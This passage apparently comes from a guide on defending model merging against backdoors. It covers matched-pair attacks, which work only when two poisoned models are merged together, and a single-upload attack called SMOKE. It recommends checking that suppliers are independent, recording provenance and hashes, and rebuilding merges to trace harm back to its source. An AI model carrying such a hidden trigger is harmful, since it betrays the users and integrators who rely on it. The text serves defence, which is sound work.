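No known test reliably finds an unknown trigger, so it matters where the models came from. Chen and colleagues recommend using trusted sources, such as the official repositories of major technology companies. This would exclude much of what people merge. Several of the benign Qwen fine-tunes in their experiments came from small or little-known accounts. Zhang and colleagues mention a Japanese mathematics model built from community fine-tunes chosen for their skills.

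A less restrictive precaution is to check that the models come from independent suppliers. A matched pair works only if both models end up in the merge, so the person doing the merge can find out whether any two models share an author, employer or contractor, or whether someone recommended them as a set. If so, replacing one of the two with a model from elsewhere should be enough to break up the pair. Different account names are weak evidence of independence, because one person can open several accounts.

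Counting suppliers doesn't protect against SMOKE, which needs only one upload, so the person doing the merge has to decide whether each constituent model is worth the risk. A model specialized for safety from an unknown account isn't worth it if they can train one themselves on public examples of refusals.

Some of the models being merged are themselves merges, so their ancestors count as suppliers too. The person doing the merge should record each model's publisher, base model and known ancestors, along with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one someone tested earlier. But if harm appears a year later, the person can use the record and saved copies of the files to rebuild the same merge, then leave models out to look for the source, even if the original uploads have disappeared.
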